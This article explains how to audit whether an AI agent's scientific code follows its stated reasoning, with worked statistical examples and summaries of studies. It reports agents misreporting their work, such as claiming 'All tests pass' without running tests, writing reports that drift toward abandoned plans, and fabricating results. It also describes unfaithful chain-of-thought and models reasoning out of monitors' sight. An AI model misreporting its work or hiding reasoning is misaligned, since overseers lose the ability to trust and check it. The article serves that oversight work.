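# When an AI agent's scientific code does not do what its reasoning said: measurement and causes

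## What it means for code to depart from stated reasoning

An AI agent for computational science is a language model (a neural network that generates text) connected to software that runs programs for it. Given a researcher's question and data, the agent describes how it plans to find the answer, writes and runs code, reads the output and reports a result. The report can be anything from a two-sentence chat message to a full paper with figures. Someone who reads only the report learns the method from the agent's description, but the result comes from the code. If the code did something different, the report describes a method that did not produce the result.

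Human programmers also write code that does not do what they meant. Agents are unusual in that they write down their intentions, often at length and right next to the code, so a reader can compare the two. This comparison requires carefully defined terms, because several different failures look alike.

### The loop and the records it leaves

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run in a terminal. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds until the model outputs a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code in much the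 same way, as a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying.

Some scientific systems split the work among several agents. In *MOSAIC* (2025), the stated method and the program come from different agents. One writes a step-by-step plan, another turns the plan into code, and a third runs the code and works with the coding agent to fix any errors, for a limited number of rounds.

A run leaves four things for a reader to examine. One is the reasoning trace, which is whatever the reader can see of the text the model writes before and between its actions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shows customers the raw reasoning of its commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, the visible text is a summary written by a different model, and current Claude models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes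 a similar policy of withholding the raw reasoning and providing a summary on request.

A run also leaves the code, an execution log and a final report. Earlier versions of the code are sometimes available too, since Claude Code copies each file before editing it. The harness, not the agent, writes the execution log, which records commands, edits and outputs. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine.

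### Commitments and departures

A stated commitment is a checkable statement, in the trace or in a plan, about which formula, data or test the code will use. For example, "Take the inverse-variance weighted mean" is a commitment, but "I should be careful with the uncertainties" is not, because no code could violate it. Code departs from stated reasoning when it does not carry out the latest stated commitment that applies to it.

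The word "latest" is included because agents may revise their stated plans. If an agent plans a weighted mean, discovers that one measurement has no error bar, writes "use the plain mean instead" and codes a plain mean, the code has not departed from the agent's reasoning. Dropping 30 of 400 events for missing values is a departure if the agent wrote that it would use all 400. If the agent never said which events it would use, dropping 30 may be a bad choice, but it is not a departure because it contradicts no stated commitment. A commitment covers only the detail it states, so any code that computes a weighted mean satisfies a commitment to compute one, whichever library it calls.

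Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to study where the gap between reasoning and action opens. Language models played Texas Hold'em, and one version of the prompt required them to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule they were applying and their decision before acting. This let Wang check separately whether the decision followed from the agent's own inputs and rule, and whether the action matched the decision. The actions almost always matched, with Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicting its stated decision 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. More errors occurred earlier, in reaching the decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated a rule under which those numbers meant "raise", and announced "call". Misapplied rules of this sort made up about a third of Haiku's interpretable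 errors, but only 8% of DeepSeek's.

The misplayed hand is not a departure under the definition used here, because Haiku said "call" and called. The mistake occurred in the reasoning, before the final commitment. Wang's low rates for the last step don't imply similarly low rates in scientific code, because a poker action is a single word, whereas an analysis script can run to hundreds of lines, any of which may differ from what the agent said. It is still right to separate departures from reasoning errors. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in agents generally, also separates them, using the category "Action Mismatch" for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning.

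Code can depart from stated reasoning in two ways. In an implementation slip, the agent tries to do what it said but gets the code wrong. In a method substitution, the agent replaces the stated method, data or scale with something easier. It might use a plain average instead of a weighted one, simulated data instead of a data set that failed to download, or 100 iterations instead of the promised 10,000. A reader cannot always tell from the code alone which of the two happened.

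### Two measurements and three answers

Two laboratories measure the same quantity. One gets 10 with a standard error of 1, the other gets 12 with a standard error of 2. The agent writes in its reasoning: "take the inverse-variance weighted mean". This is the textbook choice for independent measurements. Each value counts in proportion to one over its squared error, so the second measurement counts a quarter as much as the first:

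(10 × 1 + 12 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 13 / 1.25 = 10.4

Code that carries out the commitment gives 10.4.

Now suppose the script computes a plain mean and returns 11.0. If the agent used the plain mean because it was easier, this is a method substitution.

Or suppose the agent uses `polyfit`, a function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for the programming language Python. The function fits a polynomial to data, and a polynomial of degree 0 is just a constant, so fitting one is a perfectly good way to take a weighted mean. The agent knows that inverse-variance weights are one over the squared error, and passes 1 and ¼ as the weights. But `polyfit` multiplies each residual (the gap between a data point and the fit) by its weight *before* squaring. The documentation from NumPy states that the weight applies to the unsquared residual, and that for inverse-variance weighting the user should supply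 one over the error, here 1 and ½. With the agent's weights the squaring happens twice, and the second measurement counts a sixteenth as much as the first:

(10 × 1 + 12 × 1/16) / (1 + 1/16) = 10.75 / 1.0625 ≈ 10.12

This is an easy implementation slip to make. In *Covariance matrix from polyfit*, a message to the NumPy mailing list, Schaich (2013) mentions having just learned that `polyfit` takes one over the error, not one over its square, which is "not what I'm used to".

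All three scripts run without an error message. The only warning documented for `polyfit` concerns fits that the data cannot determine, not wrongly chosen weights. None of the answers looks odd either, since they all lie between 10 and 12, and 10.12 differs from the correct weighted mean by less than a third of that mean's standard error of about 0.9. The mistake hardly matters with two data points, but in a fit to thousands of points with very unequal errors, the same line of code would make the result depend on only a handful of the most precise points.

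### When the reasoning is itself wrong

Code can match or depart from its stated reasoning whether that reasoning is good or bad, and the same two measurements illustrate all four combinations.

| | Code matches the reasoning | Code departs from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The agent writes "inverse-variance weighted mean" and the code computes it: 10.4, correct | The agent writes "inverse-variance weighted mean" and the code takes a plain mean: 11.0, wrong |
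| Unsound reasoning | The agent writes "weight each value by its error" and the code does so, giving the worse measurement double weight: 11.3, wrong | The agent writes "weight each value by its error" but the code weights by one over the squared error: 10.4, correct |

In the bottom right cell, the agent misdescribes the method but writes the standard formula anyway, perhaps because its training data contained that formula many times. The code gives the right number, but anyone who repeats the analysis from the agent's description will get 11.3. In other cases, code that departs from a bad plan could be wrong in some new way.

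The nearest counts of how often each combination occurs come from ordinary programming. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,023 programs, each with the reasoning that preceded it, from three models of late 2024 and early 2025. Human annotators judged the reasoning, and the benchmarks' own tests checked the code. Of 241 pieces of correct reasoning, 185 led to programs that passed and 56 to programs that failed, a failure rate of about 23%, although the paper's text gives 18.5%. Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 had flawed reasoning behind them.

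These counts show that good reasoning does not guarantee good code, and that the rescue case is real. They are weaker evidence on departures, because Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the code passed, not whether it matched the reasoning. The 757 programs that failed after flawed reasoning may have followed the flawed plan exactly or failed because of separate coding errors. The labels also deserve some caution. On one benchmark, all 70 of DeepSeek-R1's passing programs were labeled as having correct reasoning and all 160 of its failing ones as having incorrect reasoning. That split is suspiciously clean, and the annotators could see the execution results when they labeled the failing programs.

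Correctness can stand in for a match between reasoning and action only when there are two possible actions. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts cases of tool use four ways, by whether the agent was right about needing a tool and whether it then acted correctly. If the only options are to call the tool or not, an agent that judged wrongly and acted wrongly must have acted on its judgement. Code can be wrong in many ways, so an agent can reason wrongly and write wrong code that still does not do what its reasoning said.

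Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to what is needed in *ReCode*. While building a set of good and bad examples of reasoning about code, they checked some by hand and found what they call a "Reasoning-Implementation Gap" in both directions: good reasoning whose program failed over something minor such as a missing import, and flawed reasoning whose program passed the tests by chance. They therefore stopped relying on test results alone and had GPT-4o answer two separate questions about each example, which are also the two axes of the table: whether the reasoning was logically sound, and whether the code implemented the plan described in the reasoning. Two of the researchers then checked the examples that passed.

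### Three failures that are not departures

A departure is easily confused with *unfaithful* reasoning. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) contains the best-known test of this. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. In the cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

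Later work has found a wider range of rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 models with downloadable weights, which acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The difficulty of the hint also matters. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with simple hints and with hints that required calculation. Models often followed the simple hints without saying so. With the harder hints, most models did this at close to the rate expected by chance, because a calculation too long to do in one pass has to appear in the text. Other researchers truncate or corrupt the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

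None of this involves comparing reasoning with code, and unfaithful reasoning and a departure in the code can each occur without the other. Suppose the agent finds a file in the project folder containing the value 10.4, picks inverse-variance weighting because it reproduces that value, and writes a textbook justification that never mentions the file. The reasoning is unfaithful, but the code may still do exactly what the agent said it would. In the `polyfit` case, the code departs from the stated reasoning, even though the agent may have described its intention honestly. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to find out what caused an answer, usually by changing the input and running the model again. Finding a departure only requires comparing the reasoning and code already written. The hint results are therefore a reason not to read a trace as a full account of *why* the agent chose a method,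 but the trace is still useful as a statement of *which* method the agent said it would use.

Mistaken reasoning is a separate problem from code that departs from reasoning, and in science possibly a larger one. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a study of 400 runs by coding agents, opens with an agent repairing a program that had a series of numbered e-mail fields. The agent claimed in its reasoning that the existing code already handled every field, but the code handled only the first two. Acting on this belief, the agent submitted a faulty repair. Comparing the repair with the reasoning would show no mismatch on this point, because the repair was based on what the agent believed.

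Errors in the reasoning itself are common in scientific software. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) sorts the failures of several agents on 119 tasks, and one of its categories covers repairs that rest on an incorrect or incomplete scientific object, definition or abstraction. That category accounts for 24 of Claude Opus 5's 58 errors and 15 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 69. It describes the repair rather than the trace, so a few of these errors could be departures from better reasoning, but in most the reasoning was presumably wrong too. Catching them takes someone who knows the science, because checking that code and reasoning agree shows only that the result came from the method described, and that method may still be wrong.

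A misreport is a statement in the agent's final report or paper that does not match the code or the recorded results. Suppose an agent plans to compute an inverse-variance weighted mean, but its code takes the plain mean. If it then writes "the inverse-variance weighted mean is 11.0", it has committed both a departure and a misreport. This is the damaging combination, because the reader has no hint that anything changed. If it writes "the plain mean is 11.0" instead, it has still departed from its plan, but the report is accurate. An agent that announces the switch to a plain mean in its reasoning, codes a plain mean and then describes a weighted one in the paper has committed only a misreport. Agents do write papers that misdescribe their code. To find a misreport, a checker has to compare the paper with the code and the log, since the reasoning trace might match either the paper or the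 code.

### Why ordinary tests miss departures

A software test runs code on some input and compares the output with the expected answer, so somebody has to know that answer. *No Test Cases, No Problem* (2026), a paper on generating code for scientific workflows, contrasts scientific problems with competitive programming, where a typical task is to add up the even numbers in a list and test cases come with the problem. It is easy to see that the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 6. But when a scientist asks for the combined value of two measurements, nobody knows the answer yet, so there is nothing to compare the code's output with.

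When the correct answer isn't known, researchers have to rely on weaker checks, the most basic of which is whether the program finishes. In one computational electrodynamics task from *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce published physics papers, the agent's scripts finished without an error but produced only zeros. *PRBench* found that agents in such cases typically accept the output as valid and at worst resort to fabrication. It also notes that agents can write code that superficially resembles a named algorithm without being able to tell whether the implementation is scientifically correct. A function called `weighted_mean` that returns a plain mean would be an example.

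Another weak check is to run the code twice and see whether the results agree. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports on agents that had to repair faults in real scientific programs. The models Fable 5.1 and Astra made 358 attempts, of which 125 failed. In three tasks involving the astrophysics code PLUTO, nine of the failed attempts had changed a natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm in a routine that did not contain the fault. For one of these tasks, both the successful and the unsuccessful repairs passed comparisons between repeated runs of the agent's own code. The unsuccessful repairs could pass because a wrong logarithm produces the same error in every run.

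An agent can also write tests with definite expected values, but these may still miss mistakes, as the weighted mean shows. One sensible test gives both measurements the same error, so the weighted mean should equal the plain mean, 11.0. The correct code passes, but so does the plain mean, and so does the `polyfit` script, because equal weights stay equal when squared. A second test uses two identical measurements with different errors, so the result should be that same value. All three scripts pass again. A third test makes the second error very large, which should move the answer to 10. The plain mean fails this test because it stays at 11.0, but the `polyfit` script moves to 10 just as the correct one does.

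To catch the mistake, a test needs unequal values, errors that are unequal but not extreme, and an expected answer, 10.4, worked out independently of the script. No experiment gives this answer, so the tester has to calculate it from the agent's sentence about inverse variances and compare it with what the code returns.

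## Establishing what the agent said it would do

Before testing code against an agent's reasoning, a checker needs a list of what the agent said it would do and when it said so. Agents rarely supply such a list. They state their intentions in scattered plans, task lists and passing remarks, and later abandon some of those intentions for good reason.

### Building a dated list

The checker first collects five records: the plan (if the agent wrote one), the visible trace, every version of the code, the execution log and the final report. Every version of the code is needed because an earlier one may have produced the reported result. The checker copies each commitment from the plan and the trace in the agent's exact words and notes the step where it appears. The checker then uses the log to identify the code that produced the reported result, and compares that code with the latest commitment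 on each point.

Suppose an agent has to estimate the half-life of a radioactive sample from detector counts in 60 time bins. In order, its records might look like this:

| Step | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | "Fit an exponential to all 60 bins. Use 1,000 bootstrap samples for the error bar." |
| 2 | Code, version 1 | Fits all 60 bins, no error bar yet |
| 3 | Log | The detector was saturated in the first five bins |
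| 4 | Trace | "The first five bins are saturated, so fit bins 6 to 60." |
| 5 | Code, version 2 | Fits bins 6 to 60, draws 100 bootstrap samples |
| 6 | Log | Version 2 runs and prints a half-life with an error bar |
| 7 | Report | "We fitted bins 6 to 60, with 1,000 bootstrap samples." |

The plan commits the agent to fitting certain bins and drawing a certain number of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data, which show how much the answer varies). The agent replaced the first commitment at step 4, so version 2 correctly leaves out five bins. It never replaced the second, so drawing 100 samples departs from the plan, and the report's figure of 1,000 is wrong. A checker would count two departures by comparing version 2 only with the original plan, and none by comparing it only with the agent's latest remark.

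A test that counted the revision at step 4 as a departure would favour agents that ignore problems in their data. But a revision can still be bad science. If the agent had dropped the five bins because the half-life disagreed with a textbook value, the code would match the reasoning, but the reasoning would be faulty. The agent's reason for each revision is therefore worth copying out too.

A statement's date also shows whether it is a commitment or a description. If the agent had written "I excluded the saturated bins" only after dropping them, that sentence would be a description, and the original plan would still have applied when the code ran.

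If a statement is too vague for any code to violate, such as "handle outliers appropriately", the checker should record it as uncheckable, not as fulfilled. The agent will also have made many choices it said nothing about. The checker should count these separately as undocumented, because treating silence as agreement would give the highest scores to the agents that say least.

### Plans, logs and reports in ordinary use

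Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, automated a comparison of this kind for 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and more than four-fifths come from Claude Code. The work is general software development, not science, but the sessions give some idea of what records agents leave and how well those records agree.

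A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps from the agent's text and the claims from its final report. Fixed rules then sorted every planned step, claim and tool call into one of six types: reading, writing, executing, network access, orchestration (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other. This turns each session into three sequences, for the plan, the log and the report. The divergence between plan and log is

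divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a data file, download a calibration table, write a script and run it. It actually reads the file, writes the script and runs it, then reads the output, edits the script and runs it again:

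- Plan: read, network, write, execute
- Log: read, write, execute, read, write, execute

The longest common subsequence is read, write, execute. That is three of the four planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The extra actions at the end don't affect the score. An agent that downloaded the table before reading the file would also get 0.25, so a skipped step and one done out of order can get the same score.

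Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. If the agent reports "I downloaded the calibration table, wrote the script and ran it", its claims match two of the six actions, and omission is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Repair is the share of the report's sequence that appears in order in the plan, minus the share that appears in order in the log. Here all three reported steps appear in order in the plan but only two do in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive repair score means the report resembles the plan more than what the agent did.

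In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims, and the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because no short summary could list 59 actions. Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One included the statement "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them.

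Neither omission nor divergence is a good predictor of whether a developer will later correct the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the code, and divergence did not predict such corrections (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This may be because agents sometimes depart from a bad plan to fix it, or write bad code while following their plan.

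Repair had a median of zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). An increase in divergence from 0 to 1 was associated with a 0.77 increase in repair (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.90), and adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the estimate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back toward those plans.

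Part of this rise follows from the definitions. At zero divergence the log contains the entire plan in order, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and repair cannot be positive. Higher divergence makes positive scores possible but does not guarantee them, since a report could still follow the log. But in the most divergent sessions, the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. This is a good reason for a checker to take commitments from the plan and the trace, and never to reconstruct them from the final report.

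### What automatic extraction gets wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand the plans that the model extracted from 50 passages. Of the 171 planned steps it extracted, 33 did not appear in the text as intentions. Some came from the agent's description of a fix, and others from a plan that the agent was describing rather than proposing. The model also missed a clearly stated intention in nine of the 50 passages. Invented steps that the agent never took would inflate the measured divergence, so the figure of 28% may be somewhat too high. Requiring an exact quotation for every planned step makes invented ones easy to catch. They draw no conclusions from their model judge's verdicts on individual claims, because the judge proved too lenient.

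The choice of source for the agent's plan matters even more. Some agents keep a structured task list and also describe their plans in prose. In the 535 sessions with both, the average F1 between them was only 0.275. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when each source contains most of what is in the other. Agents usually write the task list early, based on the user's request, and the prose plans later, after reading the code, to describe the next few edits. "Analyse the decay data" and "fit bins 6 to 60" can both accurately describe the same work. The later, more specific statement normally takes precedence when judging the code, but the earlier one still applies to anything the later one does not mention.

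The study pooled all of a session's planned steps, including any the agent later replaced. Suppose the agent in the calibration example finds a copy of the table already on disk, writes "no need to download it" and skips the download. Its divergence is still 0.25, although it did what it last said it would do.

Divergence can also miss a real mismatch, which is a worse error for scientific work. The agent in the background section said it would compute an inverse-variance weighted mean but computed a plain one. Its divergence is zero because it planned to read the measurements, write a script and run it, and did so in that order. The script with the wrong `polyfit` weights and the correct script also score zero, because all three scripts differ only in their contents. If the agent reports that it wrote a script and ran it, repair is zero as well. Divergence measures whether an agent's activities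 followed the planned order, so it can't estimate how often scientific code departs from stated reasoning.

### Following a plan that someone else wrote

The plan often comes from the user or the harness, and it becomes the agent's stated commitment only when the agent adopts it. If a protocol calls for a weighted mean, and the agent writes "a plain mean is enough here" and computes one, it has disobeyed the protocol but followed its own reasoning. A checker should list instructions separately from the agent's commitments, since disobeying instructions may matter just as much as departing from commitments.

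*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied how well agents follow such instructions. It analysed 21,120 runs in which four models used SWE-agent, a harness for repairing bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's standard prompt sets out four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The paper compared this plan with seven variations, including no plan.

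The compliance score combines three fractions. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order is the share of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that the agent either planned or performed, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that navigates, patches and submits, skipping both kinds of test, gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its overall score is 0.63, which is rather high for an agent that skipped half the plan.

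The table gives the average overall score under six of the variations. In each cell, the first number is for runs that fixed the bug and the second is for runs that did not. The scores measure compliance with the modified plan, not the standard one.

| Change to the standard plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
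| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Runs of existing tests added at start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary of changes added at end | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Plan repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

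Adding a summary at the end barely changed compliance except for DeepSeek-R1, so that row is a fair guide to the standard plan for the other three models. The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added phases (its fidelity was 0.99) but often skipped or reordered the planned ones. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones.

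Removing the whole plan reduced the number of bugs every model fixed, but Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan could do more harm than none. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently than they did with no plan, and they fixed fewer bugs. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because it produced malformed tool calls in 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase. Many of its failures therefore had little to do with strategy.

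Adding phases helped little, even when the phases were good practice. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran the project's existing tests unprompted, and telling them to do so hardly changed their results. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs with the added instruction, probably because the long test output distracted it from finding and repairing the fault.

When the plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more readily and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191. That gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at bugs whose outcomes were the same across repeated runs.

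Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models. This fits the idea that an early plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate in the prompt. If the same is true of an agent's own plans, a checker should look most closely at commitments the agent made long before writing the relevant code.

Compliance is still a poor measure of quality. Successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 mini's successful runs tended to be slightly less compliant. Some runs under the standard plan failed because the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring compliance rather than maximising it.

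The exact scores probably won't apply to current agents, since all four models date from 2025 or earlier. They also depend on the task. On 31 problems from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Liu and colleagues suggest applying their method to scientific agents, with phases such as hypothesis, experiment and analysis. The method would detect an agent that skipped the analysis, but not one that used the wrong formula in it.

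### When the reasoning is summarised, hidden or missing

A checker often has little reasoning to work with. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, or 11.5%, contained any visible thinking. The median thinking passage was 40 characters, about as long as "Now I'll fix the weights in the script." Most of the plans came from the agents' ordinary messages. The extractor found no plan in about half of the sessions with a log.

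Anthropic and OpenAI show customers at most a summary of their models' reasoning. OpenAI's interface also returns a count of the reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors offer. A checker can learn from the count how much the model wrote, but not which formula it chose.

A summary of the agent's reasoning can turn a checkable commitment into a vague one. If the model writes "weight each value by one over its squared error" and the summary reads "combined the two measurements", any code that combines them would fit the summary. A summary might also leave out a change of mind, such as the remark at step 4 in the half-life example, without which dropping five bins would look like a departure from the plan. If the reasoning is missing altogether, a checker may still find that the code violates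 the written plan, but will struggle to tell an implementation slip from a method substitution, because that depends on what the agent intended.

Recent models also need to write less down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, the institute measured which maths problems a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would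 take such a student up to about six minutes.

This trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training improves, and predicted that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers had already noticed Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's documentation for the model, as quoted by The Stack, describes reasoning that is shorter and sometimes empty, and that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

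A model's written reasoning may omit the steps that a checker of scientific code wants to see. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra appears to work out elementary steps internally and write out only the crucial ones. Choosing how to average two measurements is elementary for such a model, but an error there can change the result.

Models still rely on written reasoning, however. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested reasoning models with downloadable weights on mathematical benchmarks and found that erasing their written reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Larger models solved more problems in one pass, but the share that needed written reasoning did not shrink. Long derivations may therefore stay visible in the reasoning text, at least where developers publish it, while small choices of method disappear from it.

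A checker who can influence the run can partly solve this problem by having the agent state its method in a file before it writes any code. The file should specify the formula, the data, any exclusions, the statistical test and the number of iterations. This works even if the model's reasoning is hidden, because the file is part of the agent's visible output. If the method changes, the agent should add a dated entry describing the change and the reason for it before editing the code. Otherwise the checker will again have to guess whether the agent changed its mind or failed to do what it said.

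## Comparing the reasoning with the code by reading both

Once a checker has a dated list of commitments and the code that produced the result, the simplest test is to read them side by side. This is a static audit, meaning nobody runs the code. The reader can be a person or a model judge, which is a language model asked to score or classify another model's work. Some studies cover tens of thousands of programs, so model judges do most of the reading and people check a sample of their verdicts. The findings depend on what the judge is asked and how often it answers incorrectly.

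### One verdict or several

The half-life script from the previous section fit an exponential and used bins 6 to 60, as the agent had said it would, but it drew 100 bootstrap samples instead of 1,000.

If a judge must give a single verdict on whether the code implements the reasoning, "no" is correct, but it doesn't show that the half-life is unaffected and that only its error bar was computed from fewer samples than the reasoning specified. A judge working quickly might also say "yes", because most of the script matches the reasoning. Judging each commitment separately gives two matches and one mismatch, and anyone can check each answer against a line of code. This takes longer, and it only works if the list of commitments is complete.

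A judge can also score the reasoning and the code separately, to distinguish a bad plan from a bad program. The prompt that Fan and colleagues wrote for *ReCode* asks GPT-4o about both, but then squeezes the two judgements into one of three answers:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | The reasoning is flawed, and the code implements it |
| "No" | The reasoning is sound, and the code implements it |
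| "None" | Anything else, mainly code that does not implement its reasoning |

When the code ignores the plan, the judge therefore gives the same label whether the plan was good or bad. The judge must also explain its answer in a second line, so a reader could still tell the two cases apart by reading the explanations.

The merged label suited Fan and colleagues because they wanted clean examples of good and bad reasoning for a benchmark of how well models tell the two apart. They discarded the mismatches, which are the cases needed to count departures. In a side analysis, they used the same three categories to sort 44,000 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had written for programming problems, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They kept 33,146. The judge considered the code in the other 10,854 (24.7%) inconsistent with the reasoning. This is close to a direct count of departures, although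 they did not present it as one.

This judge may be unreliable, however. It found flawless reasoning and matching code in 11,509 programs, yet 8,376 of these (73%) failed their tests. A sound plan that the code faithfully carries out should usually produce a working program, so the judge probably missed many errors in the reasoning, the code or both. Programs whose reasoning it rated as flawed failed only slightly more often (77%). The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 91 of the 100 cases they labelled, but people who read the same text may well miss the same errors.

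### Subtracting one score from the other

*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) scored the reasoning and the code separately and measured the difference between the two scores. It tested 14 open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 92 tasks from five programming games. Each game has its own small programming language, which the models have probably seen little of. A model may therefore describe a correct solution in its reasoning but fail to write it in the game's language.

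The models had up to five attempts at each task and saw the error messages in between. If all the attempts failed, GPT-5.5 read the reasoning, code and error output from the last one and gave two scores:

| Score | Plan | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No workable strategy | Does not run, for example because the parser rejects it |
| 1 | Some relevant ideas, but not the core of the algorithm | Can be parsed, but the logic is badly broken |
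| 2 | Mostly the right strategy, with missing or wrong details | Nearly right, with a local bug such as a wrong address |
| 3 | The right strategy | Passes all or almost all tests |

The reasoning-execution gap is the plan score minus the implementation score. Solved tasks automatically get 3 for both, so their gap is zero. The last column of the next table excludes solved tasks and is calculated from the published averages and solve counts.

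| Game | What the model has to write | Plan | Implementation | Gap | Gap on unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOX-256 | Assembly code that draws a pattern | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SIC-1 | Programs built from a single instruction | 1.71 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| TIS-100 | Parallel programs that pass values to each other | 1.97 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Human Resource Machine | Step-by-step programs with 11 instructions | 2.07 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
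| MHRD | Circuits built from one kind of logic gate | 2.60 | 2.54 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Human Resource Machine has the second-smallest gap overall but the largest on unsolved tasks. Its overall gap is small because the models solved 31% of its tasks, and each solved task counts as a gap of zero. Leaving out MHRD, models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 0.56, against 1.02 for models specialised in code. Solved tasks also complicate this comparison, because the reasoning models solved more than twice as large a share.

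The implementation score mostly measures whether the code works, so a gap shows that a model's ideas were better than its program, but not that the program departed from them. Two of the examples that Pola and colleagues publish, both from Codestral 22B, illustrate this problem.

In one case, the model had to build a multiplexer, a circuit that outputs its first input when a selector is 0 and its second input when the selector is 1. The reasoning said to combine the second input with the selector, but the circuit combined it with the inverted selector, which made three of the eight rows of its truth table wrong. The circuit departed from the reasoning, probably because of an implementation slip. The judge gave the plan a 1, because the reasoning had confused two kinds of gate, and also gave the implementation a 1, so the gap between the two scores was zero.

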